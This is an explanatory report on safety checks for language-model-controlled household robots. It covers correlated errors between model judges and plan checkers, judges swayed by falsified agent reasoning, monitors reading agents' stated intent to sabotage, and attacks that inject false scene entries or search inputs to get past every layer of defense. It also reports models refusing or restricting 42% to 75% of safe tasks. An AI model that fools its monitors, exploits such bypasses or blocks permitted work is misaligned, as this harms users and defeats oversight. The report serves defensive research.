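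Models can also report the usual form of something instead of what an image shows. *HumanSightBench* (2026) describes leading models sharing this failure, for example by correcting a misspelled word when asked to copy it. The same tendency could lead several models to describe an ordinary bowl of soup and leave out the spoon, but the study does not establish how common this tendency is.

Finally, developers may have concentrated their safety training on harmful requests. The commercial models tested by Cui and colleagues agreed to a harmful goal in at most 0.7% of single-image cases, but they earned full marks on only 22% to 46% of the tasks that needed precautions. Part of this gap arises because a precaution has more parts to get right than a refusal. When only the choice of response is counted, GPT-6 Astra erred about equally often on image sequences that called for refusal (32%) and those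 that called for precautions (30%). Claude Opus 5.5 erred more often when precautions were needed (31%) than when refusal was (20%), which fits the explanation.

### Shared over-caution

Different models also tend to restrict safe tasks. The commercial models tested by Cui and colleagues refused or added an unnecessary question or precaution in 42% to 75% of the safe single-image cases. Disputed labels do not explain this, because three further experts who labeled 50 of these tasks without seeing the official answers judged any response other than proceeding acceptable in only 4%.

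Layered checks combine these restrictions, because any one check can hold up a task. Suppose a robot used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to check the same safe tasks. If their false alarms overlapped as much as possible, at least one model would flag 49% of the tasks. The figure would be 70% if the false alarms were independent and 91% if they never overlapped. If a developer picks two models because they detect different hazards, the models may also raise different false alarms.

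Training can make a model miss fewer hazards but restrict more safe situations. After Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 40,000 safety examples, its miss rate on image sequences fell from 23% to zero, but the share of safe sequences it restricted rose from 47% to 72%.

Over-caution can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. In another *HomeSafe-Bench* clip, a robot is about to put frozen food into hot oil, which would make the oil splash. The open model InternVL3.5-8B raised the alarm 1.6 seconds before the dangerous movement began, because it predicted that the robot might drop the food. The benchmark's basic detection rate doesn't account for timing or reasons, so it counts this alarm as a detected hazard.

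## Is a different model a better plan checker than the planner's own?

If the scene model in the soup example lists the metal spoon but the planner still proposes to microwave the soup, the plan checker has to catch a mistake that the planner missed. On the imaginary robot, the checker is the same language model with a different prompt, and the developer could replace it with another model. To compare the two, the developer needs to know what share of the planner's dangerous plans each would let through, which is its conditional miss rate. Most of the evidence comes from models answering exam questions and models judging chat replies, because robot studies have hardly tested this.

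### Six possible checkers

| Plan checker | What it shares with the planner |
|---|---|
| The planner rechecks its plan in the same conversation | The model and all the reasoning that led to the plan |
| A fresh copy with a new prompt | The model |
| A different model from the same company | Probably much of the training data and many of the training methods |
| A model from another company | Much of the public text that both companies trained on |
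| A smaller trained classifier | Public text, plus the planner's gaps if the planner's model labeled its training examples |
| A panel of models that debate | Whatever its members share with the planner |

All six also share the scene model unless the developer gives the checker another source.

The first two options differ in whether the checker's context shows that the plan is its own. *Self-Attribution Bias*, a 2026 paper on AI monitors, reports that a model can evaluate the same action differently merely because it appears to be the model's own work. The effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful actions on a computer. A fresh copy without the planner's conversation in its context avoids this cue, but it still has the same knowledge gaps as the planner.

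Models' favoritism toward their own answers may be weaker than it first appeared. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that early studies counted a model as biased for preferring its own answers even when those answers were better. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or no sign that the four models it tested resisted machine-verified corrections to their own drafts.

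### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and a smaller set of ratings of job applicants. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same option on questions that both got wrong.

| | Helm leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
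|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 60% | 42.3% |
| Expected if each picked a wrong option at random | 33.3% | 12.7% |

The chance figures depend on the number of wrong options. A Helm question has three, so two models that pick among them at random match one time in three. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine, so the chance of a match is one in nine, and the questions with fewer options raise the average to 12.7%.

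The 60% is not a conditional miss rate, because it leaves out every question that only one model got wrong. It matters most for a checker that works out its own answer and compares. Suppose a planner answers 100 questions wrongly and the checker would get 50 of those wrong too. With 60% agreement, the checker approves 30 of the planner's wrong answers, compared with about 17 if its own wrong answers were random. (When a checker can only approve or reject a dangerous plan, there is just one wrong verdict, so two checkers that both miss always agree.)

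When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, that model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong. A weak plan checker could reject a strong planner's good plans for the same reason.

A shared company explained only part of the agreement between models. On Helm it added 2.2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. On Hugging Face, a shared company added 6.6 points, higher accuracy about 5, and a shared base architecture another 7.6. Models from different companies can also be closely connected. One Google model and one from the company Writer have no publicly stated relationship, but they gave the same answer on 99.87%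 of the questions that both got wrong.

### Allowing for chance

Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). For two models that are right half the time, the figure is 50%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA that removes this effect:

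similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A CAPA of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. On multiple-choice questions, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option. For yes-or-no verdicts, it equals phi when both checkers have the same miss rate. The two plan checkers with a phi of 0.4 in the earlier example gave the same verdict on 892 of 1,000 hazardous plans. Independent checkers with the same miss rates would agree on 820 on average, so CAPA is (892 − 820) / (1,000 − 820) = 0.4.

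Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

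The paper calls this affinity bias, but an unbiased judge could produce the same pattern. If it shares a false belief with the model it is judging, it will mark the wrong answer as correct. A robot developer who hides which model wrote a plan may therefore reduce favoritism, but this cannot give the judge knowledge it lacks.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Newer models from different companies also make correlated errors, as Yang's judges of computer commands did. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three Gemini models to pick the better of two chat replies. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among the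 Gemini models.

Error rates weaken the case for a small checker, even though leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with small open models. The last column below is approximate because it applies the formula for the joint miss rate to published averages.

| Second judge | Its own error rate | Phi with a leading model | Its error rate where the leading model erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model from another company | 11% | 0.42 | 48% |
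| Small open model | 34% | 0.07 | 43% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0 | 50% |

The small model would catch slightly more of the leading model's mistakes, but a coin toss would catch nearly as many. The small model's errors have a low correlation with the leading model's, but it makes so many that it would also dispute about a third of the leading model's correct choices. Training a small model to check plans can reduce its misses, but Cui and colleagues found that it can also increase over-caution.

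### Checking one's own answers

Lu, Teehan and colleagues directly compared models checking their own answers, answers from the same model family, and answers from other families (*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, 2025). They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, none about robots. They measured a checker's value by how much more accurate its accepted answers were than all the answers it checked.

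Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked itself. More accurate models were more likely than weaker ones to approve their own wrong answers, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families. Checking between families also helped less when the two models' answers were more alike.

One explanation is that strong reasoning models have already checked their work, which leaves fewer mistakes that the same model can find on a second pass. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1% to 2% for two older families.

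### Pairings on household plans

*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, by Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), comes closest to testing these pairings on robot plans. A judge model marks steps that are unnecessary, contradictory or missing, a planner model revises the plan, and the two repeat this up to five times. The researchers tried all 16 pairings of four models on 100 recorded household tasks. Each cell gives recall (the share of faulty steps that the judge flagged) and then precision (the share of flagged steps that were faulty).

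| Judge | GPT o4-mini as planner | DeepSeek-R1 as planner | Gemini 2.5 as planner | LLaMA 4 Scout as planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | **88% / 90%** | 90% / 80% | 85% / 91% | 89% / 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% / 99% | **68% / 100%** | 62% / 100% | 66% / 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84% / 98% | 86% / 97% | **89% / 99%** | 89% / 96% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 76% / 92% | 81% / 90% | 79% / 93% | **75% / 89%** |

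Same-model pairs, in bold, did no worse than mixed pairs, with an average recall of 80% compared with 79% and an average precision of 94.5% compared with 93.4%. The choice of judge mattered far more, since DeepSeek-R1 as judge missed about a third of the faulty steps whichever model revised the plan.

However, this experiment could not reveal a shared blind spot, because the original plans were recordings of people and the planner models had not made the mistakes that the judges were looking for. The mistakes were also mostly harmless, such as picking up a remote control during a cooking task. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) likewise looks for misplaced, missing and redundant steps, such as making tea without adding any tea. A model could be excellent at finding these errors and still miss a physical hazard, such as a metal spoon sparking in a microwave.

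### Panels and debates

A panel can give a false sense of certainty when its members share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their average phi was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average phi)

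For this panel, the result is 2.2. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Letting any single judge veto would not have caught those 51 errors. The items came from a collection built to study human disagreement, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

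Debate lets the models on a panel revise their verdicts. Wang, Zhao and Zhang (2025) apply it to robots in *MADRA*, a system that screens instructions before any planning starts. Three models each give a verdict with reasons. A fourth model, the critic, scores each argument on its logic, evidence, clarity and how well it accounts for the risks. The three models receive the scores and one another's arguments, then answer again. The debate ends when all three agree. If they still disagree after the last round, a majority vote decides.

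The test set, SafeAware-VH, has 400 dangerous household instructions and 400 safe ones that resemble them. For instance, putting a metal bowl in the microwave is dangerous, but putting in a ceramic one is safe. Each cell below shows the share of dangerous instructions rejected, then the share of safe ones rejected.

| Critic | Debaters: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, Qwen | Debaters: DeepSeek, Llama 3, Qwen |
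|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 93.5% / 12.2% | 67.5% / 3.5% |
| DeepSeek | 83.5% / 5.8% | 75.3% / 4.3% |
| Qwen | 89.0% / 15.3% | 77.8% / 5.3% |
| Llama 3 | 93.0% / 35.8% | 87.3% / 24.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.0% / 29.5% | 85.5% / 6.5% |

Using the same model as both critic and debater had no consistent effect. Of all the critics, GPT-3.5 caught the most hazards with the first team, which included another copy of GPT-3.5, and the fewest with the second team, which did not. The stricter combinations of critic and team generally also rejected more safe instructions.

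Debate did more to reduce false alarms than to catch extra hazards. Across eight base models, it cut rejections of safe instructions by 5 to 26 percentage points relative to a single model with a safety prompt, and raised rejections of dangerous instructions by 0 to 11 points. With GPT-3.5, rejections of safe instructions fell from 33.6% to 7.9%, while rejections of dangerous ones stayed at 90.7%. Fewer false alarms are valuable for a household robot, and a debate's 10 to 15 seconds is a tolerable delay before the robot moves.

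The stopping rule does not help with hazards that all the debaters miss. The debaters agreed at the outset on 62% of instructions, so they never debated those. If all three overlook the spoon, the system accepts the instruction without debate. According to the paper, MADRA may fail when a hazard lies outside the models' knowledge.

### A pilot with same-model judges

Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, tested judges that ran on the same small model as the agent they were checking. The agent answered questions by searching paragraphs of text and did not control a robot. Fixed rules checked its work first, for example by rejecting empty answers, and the judges saw only what the rules had passed. Over 47 runs, the rules led to eight corrections and the judges to one. In that one case, the judges caught a placeholder given in place of an answer, and the researchers could then write a three-line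 rule to catch the same error.

The plan judge rejected all five plans it saw, usually because the plan did not "guarantee" what a search would find, which no plan could do. The agent then worked without a plan. This happened to help, since 12 of the 15 runs without a plan succeeded, compared with 1 of the 12 runs with one.

Afoud and Wu attribute the judges' weakness to blind spots shared with the agent. Their pilot cannot confirm this because it had no judge from a different model for comparison. It also produced no confidently wrong answers, the mistakes such a judge is meant to catch.

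They propose two fairer tests. The first uses a stronger model to check a weaker agent. This need not add much computation, because a judge makes one or two calls per subtask and the agent makes seven to 13. The second limits the judge to questions for which the fixed rules have supplied the evidence. In the soup kitchen, a rule could detect both a metal object and a microwave in the plan, and the judge would then check whether the spoon will still be in the bowl when the heating starts. The drawback is that the judge won't check for hazards that no rule covers.

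### Capability against difference

The best argument for using the same model as the checker is that developers tend to choose the most capable planner they can afford, so any other model may know less about kitchens. Checking can also be easier than planning, because the planner has to find a workable order for a dozen steps while the checker only has to look for what might go wrong.

Lu and colleagues' results suggest that this advantage depends on the kind of mistake. Checking helped most on mathematics and logic problems and least on factual questions, where the checker needs much the same knowledge as the model that answered. In the soup plan, the planner may have learned that metal sparks in a microwave but lost track of the spoon, in which case a fresh copy would have a good chance of catching the mistake. If the model never learned that metal sparks, a fresh copy will approve the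 plan too.

A good planner will already have corrected many of the mistakes it can recognize, so plans with the second kind of mistake are overrepresented among those that reach the checker. This favors using a different model as the checker. A comparably capable model from another company is a sensible default for now, although Hossain and colleagues' figures give little reason to expect it to do much better than a different model from the planner's company. A much weaker model is hard to justify solely on the grounds that it is different. If only the planner's own model is available, having a fresh copy check the plan is better than rechecking it in the same conversation.

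### A crossed experiment

To settle the question for robots, researchers would need to have several models plan for the same hazardous scenes, and then have every model check every plan. No published robot study appears to have done so. All the models should receive a correct scene model, so that perception errors do not affect the result. The checkers should see neither the author's name nor the planner's reasons, which RuleGraph, the system in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, already withholds from its judge. (How much else a checker should see is a separate question.)

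Fixed rules, rather than another language model, should decide which plans are dangerous. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) provides a suitable method. Its simulator attaches a danger condition to each action, such as leaving a knife within a child's reach, and a plan counts as dangerous if it triggers one. Of the 23 models tested, the best planner failed to produce a valid plan on only 0.4% of tasks but produced a dangerous one on 28.3%. Even very good planners would therefore produce many dangerous plans for the checkers to catch.

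The main score would be each checker's conditional miss rate on each planner's dangerous plans. Here is an invented result for a strong model and a weak one:

| Checker | Misses among the strong planner's dangerous plans | Misses among the weak planner's dangerous plans |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 30% | 10% |
| Weak model | 40% | 50% |

Both models are worse at checking their own plans. Part of that gap could arise because one planner's dangerous plans are harder to spot, so the fair measure of the same-model penalty uses all four miss rates: (30 + 50 − 10 − 40) / 2, or 15 percentage points. The strong model is still the better checker of its own plans, missing 30% of the dangerous ones while the weak model misses 40%. A developer choosing a checker needs that direct comparison and the share of safe plans each checker rejects.

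The experiment would have to be fairly large. To reliably tell a 30% miss rate from a 40% one, the checkers would need to judge about 350 dangerous plans each if they judge separate sets, and probably fewer if they judge the same ones. If 28.3% of a planner's plans are dangerous, it would need about 1,250 tasks to produce 350 dangerous plans, and a safer planner would need more.

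## How much should a plan checker be shown?

Hiding the planner's reasons from the checkers allows a fair comparison of models, but on a working robot it can also hide hazards. A checker that receives only "put the bowl in the microwave" cannot detect a metal spoon in the bowl. But every extra input is another way for the planner's mistakes, or a user's tricks, to influence the checker.

### What each input reveals

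| Input | Errors it can make visible | Errors or manipulation it can carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The plan alone | Impossible or plainly dangerous steps, such as microwaving a fork | Anything the plan leaves out, such as a spoon already in the bowl |
| The user's instruction | A plan that does something other than what the user asked | False reassurance, such as "the knife is foam" |
| The planner's reasoning | Mistaken assumptions and openly stated bad intentions | Confident false claims |
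| The scene model | Dangerous combinations of objects and people | Missing, mislabeled or outdated objects |
| Raw images | Objects that the scene model omits | The camera's blind spots, and misleading writing in view |
| A simulated outcome | Effects that build up over several steps | Errors in the map behind the simulation, and effects it does not model |

A plan by itself can hide hazards, such as a route through a construction area. In a controlled test, *GARV* added the missing details to the plans, which exposed all 12 hazards the researchers had hidden behind harmless-looking steps. The safe plans still passed.

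### Information against independence

Suppose a planner produces an unsafe plan in 10% of hazardous tasks, and a developer can choose among three checkers. To measure each checker's correlation with the planner, the developer also writes an unsafe plan for every task the planner handled safely. The miss rates below are invented.

| Checker | Misses among the planner's unsafe plans | Misses among the developer's unsafe plans | Phi with the planner | Hazardous tasks in which an unsafe plan gets through |
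|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the plan | 50% | 50% | 0 | 5% |
| Also sees the scene | 35% | 10% | 0.23 | 3.5% |
| Is also swayed by the planner's reasoning | 60% | 10% | 0.42 | 6% |

The plan-only checker's errors are uncorrelated with the planner's, yet it lets more unsafe plans through than the checker that sees the scene. The conditional miss rate, in the second column, is the measure that matters.

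An ordinary test could hide the danger of showing a checker the planner's reasoning. Over the planner's and the developer's unsafe plans combined, the swayed checker misses 15% and the plan-only checker misses 50%, but the swayed checker is the worst of the three on this robot. Developers should therefore test a checker on unsafe plans from their own planner, including any reasoning the checker would normally see.

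### The planner's reasoning

The best argument for showing a plan checker the model's reasoning comes from software agents that misbehave knowingly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that such models often write their intentions in their reasoning, in phrases like "Let's sabotage", so a monitor that reads it can catch more misbehavior than a monitor that sees only actions. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that monitors did much worse when they saw only a model's actions or final answers. In some examples, the reasoning mentioned a hint that had influenced the final answer, but the answer itself did not.

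Reading an agent's reasoning can also lead a judge to abandon a correct verdict. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) used 800 recorded runs by web-browsing agents. A language model rewrote the agents' reasoning but left their actions and the screenshots unchanged, and nine vision-language models judged whether each agent had completed its task. In one run, the agent chose March 31 as a check-in date instead of March 30. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked this as a failure, but changed its verdict to success when given rewritten reasoning that included a claim that the date was correct.

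False claims of progress raised the share of failed runs that GPT-4o approved from about 29% to 56%. With written captions instead of screenshots, the share rose from about 23% to 41%. GPT-4o had evidence against the false claims in both versions, so a plan checker that is given the camera image may not use it to test what the planner tells it. A warning not to trust the reasoning reduced the effect on GPT-4o by only a third.

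But without the reasoning, several judges recognized fewer of the successful runs, and o4-mini's rate fell by about 13 percentage points. A plan checker might likewise reject a safe plan because the purpose of an odd-looking step is unclear.

These judges assessed finished web tasks, not the safety of robot plans, and the false claims were deliberate. But a planner can also mislead a checker by mistake. If it has never learned that gilded rims spark in microwaves, it may write that the bowl is suitable.

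One way to limit the damage is to let the reasoning count only against a plan. The checker first judges the plan without seeing the reasoning. If it approves the plan, it then reads the reasoning and can withdraw its approval. Openly stated bad intentions can still stop the robot, but a persuasive argument cannot get a rejected plan approved. This does not help when the checker rejects a safe plan because it lacks an explanation, and nobody appears to have tested the method on robots.

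### A judge that sees the outcome

*PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) keeps the judge separate from the planner and gives it the results of a simulation. The software builds an interactive simulation from the robot's map of a room, and a language model determines what the robot can do with each object. The plan then runs in the simulation, where fixed rules block impossible steps, such as a one-armed robot opening a fridge while holding a mug. The judge, GPT-5, receives the user's request and a list of what changed between the start and end of the plan. It labels the plan correct, incorrect or unsafe, and gives a reason that the planner can use to try again.

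Excluding a task that the robot should always refuse, GPT-5's plans succeeded in 24% of runs at first and 88% after up to five rounds of feedback. The smaller GPT-5 Mini improved from 8% to 48%. The fixed rules and the judge together produced these gains, and Gauthier and colleagues did not vary what the judge could see.

The judge's messages show why a plan's outcome is useful. After one plan for "prep the veggies", the judge flagged that the robot had used a knife and left it about 0.75 meters from a person. That distance would not appear in the request or a list of steps. The judge also needs the request, because without it the judge could not determine that preparing the vegetables meant slicing both of them.

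The request can mislead as well. In one task, the user asks the robot to place a bomb on a laptop and activate it, and explains that the bomb is a film prop. The judge reliably flagged the resulting plans, and it also held firm when a user claimed that a knife was foam. (RoboGuard takes the stricter approach of hiding the user's prompt from the model that writes its safety rules.)

If the judge compares only the start and end of a plan, it can miss a hazard that occurs in between. In the soup plan, the microwave is off at both points, so the list of changes might not show that it ran with a metal spoon inside. The judge can instead examine the changes after every step, but this takes many more model calls. Neither method can reveal a spoon that is missing from the robot's map.

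Other systems put the safety model inside the planning process. *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a second language model comments on the plan while the planner is still writing it. With GPT-4o, average safety violations per task across five scenes fell from about 35 without the safety model to 18 with it. A language model counted the violations, and the comparison doesn't show whether a judge isolated from the planning process would have done better or worse.

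### A description that gives the answer away

In one part of Yang's study of software agents, a DeepSeek judge assessed the same 819 actions with and without a short human-written description of each.

| | Without the description | With the description |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions missed, general collection | 10.5% | 10.2% |
| Safe actions flagged, general collection | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Dangerous actions missed, cloud and database collection | 5 of 87 | 0 of 87 |
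| Safe actions flagged, cloud and database collection | 22.4% | 8.6% |

The description made almost no difference in the first collection, but in the second it cut misses from seven to zero, counting requests for human review as misses. The misses fell because the descriptions often named the threat, not because the judge had become better at recognizing danger. Across all three of Yang's collections, 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that gave the answer away, so Yang hid the descriptions from the judges in the main results.

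A robot developer can easily make the same mistake. If the test scenes list a "forgotten metal spoon" or an "unattended toddler", the checker's miss rate will be lower than in a real kitchen, where the scene model lists a spoon and a child. On a working robot, the closest thing to a description is the planner's summary of its plan, which won't include any hazard the planner missed.

### When there is too much to read

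A checker can have all the relevant facts and still lose track of them. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which a robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it. Many unrelated steps separate these three actions, none of which looks especially alarming alone.

To measure the problem, they inserted harmful actions like these into ordinary household plans. They tested six language models as judges in three ways:

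- The judge reads the whole plan and a description of the whole home.
- The judge reads the whole plan, but the description covers only the objects involved in it.
- The judge uses the shorter description and examines one step at a time, while another call to the model updates the state of the home after each step.

Three of the models missed many harmful plans when they had to read everything at once (21% for Llama 3.3, 47% for Mixtral and 49% for Phi-4), and they did worse when the harmful actions were farther apart. The shorter description raised the share they caught by up to about 30% on the harder plans, and going step by step helped them most.

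The other three were already good at finding the harmful plans, and going step by step mainly gave them more false alarms.

| Judge | Harmful plans missed, everything at once | Harmful plans missed, step by step | Alarms that were false, everything at once | Alarms that were false, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 19.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.5% | 14.4% | 3.7% | 24.6% |
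| Grok-3-mini | 4.5% | 5.4% | 7.1% | 31.1% |

Altaweel and colleagues attribute the false alarms to judging each step too strictly. For example, a judge might flag the robot for walking toward a trash can because it could be about to throw away something valuable. A developer should therefore try both methods with the chosen model before adopting either.

Shortening the description is riskier than these results suggest. The soup plan mentions a bowl, a microwave and a table, so a filter that keeps only those objects could remove both the spoon and the toddler from the description. The test was unlikely to reveal this problem because its harmful actions include the names of the misused objects. A safer filter would also keep every person in the room and anything inside or touching an object in the plan.

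Reorganizing the information is an alternative to cutting it. For software agents, *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) found that grouping a long record by behavior, with the evidence for each behavior, generally improved monitoring. However, monitors that found better evidence sometimes understood the agent's decision less well.

### Hazards first, plan second

A middle course is to give the checker plenty of information but control the order in which it arrives. In the soup kitchen, it would work like this:

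1. The checker receives the scene model, the user's request and the robot's skills, but no plan. It lists what could go wrong, such as the metal spoon entering the microwave or the toddler reaching something hot.
2. It reads the plan and gives a separate verdict on each hazard in the list.
3. It looks for new hazards that the plan itself would create, such as bleach in a coffee cup, since a list based on the starting scene may not include them.

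If the checker lists hazards before it receives the plan, the planner's description can't influence that list. For example, the checker will already have listed the spoon when it receives a plan that calls the bowl "microwave-safe". A checker that makes its list from the camera image might also catch a spoon that the scene model omits.

Two systems for checking robot plans already follow much of this order. RuleGraph, in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, writes its safety rules before it reads the user's instruction. On 97 long instructions, most of which mixed harmless requests with a harmful one, RuleGraph let through no harmful outcomes, while a judge that reviewed one plan for the whole instruction let through 14. The paper tested only the structure of the planning process, and two harmful outcomes got through when one planning stage had to handle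 all the rules at once. It did not test the effect of writing the rules first or hiding the planner's explanation.

SafeGate, in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, lists hazards from the command alone, then adds information about the scene, and finally adds information about the person the robot is serving. Running on GPT-4o, it authorized 93% of the safe tasks in its tests, while GPT-4o authorized only 52% when giving a verdict directly from the same information. Neither authorized an unsafe task. The hazard list may help a checker avoid needless refusals and questions, but SafeGate's hand-written hazard templates and fixed decision rules could also explain the difference. The comparison also covered only decisions made before a plan existed.

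SafeGate also gives its safety conditions to the planner, which should lead to better plans. But a hazard missing from the list is then missing from both the planner's instructions and the check on its plan. Withholding the list from the planner avoids this, but the robot will probably spend more time on plans that fail.

A good checklist makes a judge's work much easier. *IS-Bench* (2025), a test of household robots, gives its judge a list of safety tips and requires a separate verdict on each. This suits a benchmark because its designers know which hazards they put in the scene. A checker in a real kitchen has to write its own list, and its conditional miss rate will depend heavily on what it leaves out.

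No one has yet tested whether the order itself helps. A direct test would give one checker the same unsafe plans twice, once showing the plan at the start and once showing it after the checker has listed the hazards, and compare the conditional miss rates. Adding the planner's reasoning to half the trials would show whether a checker that has written its own list is less easily swayed by that reasoning.

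## Can one attack get past every layer?

A planner usually misleads its checker by accident, but a person who wants the robot to cause harm can deliberately try inputs until one gets past every layer. Error correlations measured on ordinary cases describe how often the layers fail together on those cases. They don't set an upper limit on an attacker's chance of success, because the attacker can keep searching and needs only one input that works.

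### Average cases and chosen ones

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 hazardous plans through a set of layered safety checks, and the checks block them all. The true share of hazardous plans that get past every layer could still be as high as 0.3%. If that share were 0.1%, an attacker who tried 3,000 hazardous plans at random would have a 95% chance of getting at least one through, and could then reuse it.

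Real attackers use what they learn to guide their search. Suppose three layers each accept one hazardous input in 100 and their misses are independent, so phi is zero and one input in a million gets past all three. An attacker who learns only that the robot refused needs about a million attempts on average. An attacker who learns which layer refused, and can change the part of the input that matters to that layer without disturbing the rest, needs about 100 attempts per layer, or 300 in all. A combination lock that clicks at each correct digit is easy to open for the same reason. This example favors the attacker, since a change that gets past one layer may cause another to refuse. A fair test therefore has to attack the full stack as well as each layer, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did with chat models.

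Huang and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, which determine how much an attacker can learn. A black-box attacker can only give the robot inputs, such as speech or text. A gray-box attacker knows part of the system, such as which language model it uses. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's internal weights. The researchers consider white-box attacks the most powerful and the least practical. Some robot studies use these terms more loosely, so it helps to check what the attacker in each test could see.

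### Which layers read which inputs

A survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, identifies twelve places where an attacker can first enter a robot's control system, from the training data to the motor controller. It distinguishes the entry point from the parts of the system that the attack affects later. This distinction helps identify shared failures, because two checks that read the same tampered input can both fail for the same reason.

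The table applies it to the soup robot and four inputs that an attacker might control.

| Input under attack | Instruction check | Plan checker | Rule layer | Motion filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Reads it | Receives only the resulting plan | Receives only the resulting skill calls | Receives only the resulting commands |
| Writing in the camera's view | Does not receive it | Reads it if the VLM copies it into the scene model | Affected if the VLM records it as a fact | Affected only if it changes where people appear to be |
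| Entries in the scene model | Does not receive them | Reads them | Reads them | Reads people's positions |
| The text of the plan | Does not receive it | Reads it | Reads the skill calls | Receives only the resulting commands |

An attack on the scene model can affect the most checks, just as an accidental error in it can. Only one check receives the instruction in its original wording, but this depends on how the system is connected. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes robots with several language-model modules that all read the task instruction, so a single tampered instruction reaches all of them.

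Researchers have studied these inputs unevenly. Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defenses up to August 2026. The attacks concentrate on perception and on the interface between the model and the robot's actions, while the defenses concentrate on the actions themselves. The integrity of the scene model has had comparatively little attention. (They add that these counts measure research interest and say nothing about how often attacks occur.)

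The limited evidence suggests that planners rely too heavily on the scene model. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulation, three planners given false entries adopted the attacker's goal in 79% to 99% of cases on average, and the robots carried it out in about 46% to 48%. No safety check stood in the way, and the remaining plans failed for ordinary reasons, such as an object being out of reach. *RIPA* (2026) reports a similar result for false descriptions based on laser readings. The language model acted on these descriptions even when they contradicted the robot's surroundings, and defenses that screen the text entering a language model do not cover this route.

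### RoboGuard

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a guard with two stages. RoboGuard's checker never receives the user's words, which protects it from the first of these inputs.

Before the robot starts work, a developer gives the guard a description of the robot's skills and a few general rules. The tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not harm anyone, and stay out of hazardous areas. While the robot works, a language model reads these rules together with the current scene model, which lists places, objects and the connections between them. The language model reasons through the rules one at a time and writes constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always, never or eventually happen. A constraint might forbid the robot to enter a certain area, or require it to leave a doorway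 after entering it.

The second stage contains no language model. It converts the constraints into a state machine, a diagram of permitted and forbidden situations, and runs the proposed plan through it one action at a time. If the plan ends in a permitted state, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise, the stage replaces the plan with behavior that satisfies the constraints. The paper describes this as following the user's wishes as far as safety allows, but the published procedure either accepts the whole plan or replaces it.

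Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always returns a safe plan "as determined by the safety specifications", whatever the planner proposed. This helps against an attacker, because no wording can make the second stage ignore a constraint. But the theorem does not guarantee that the language model wrote the right constraints or that the scene model is accurate. In the soup kitchen, if the language model never writes a constraint about metal in the microwave, the second stage can approve a plan that microwaves the spoon, and the theorem still holds.

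The simulated tests used 70 harmful requests in each of three kinds of environment, for 210 trials per attack. The planner was SPINE, running on GPT-4o. The strongest attacks came from RoboPAIR, an automated search for prompts that make a robot misbehave.

| Attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
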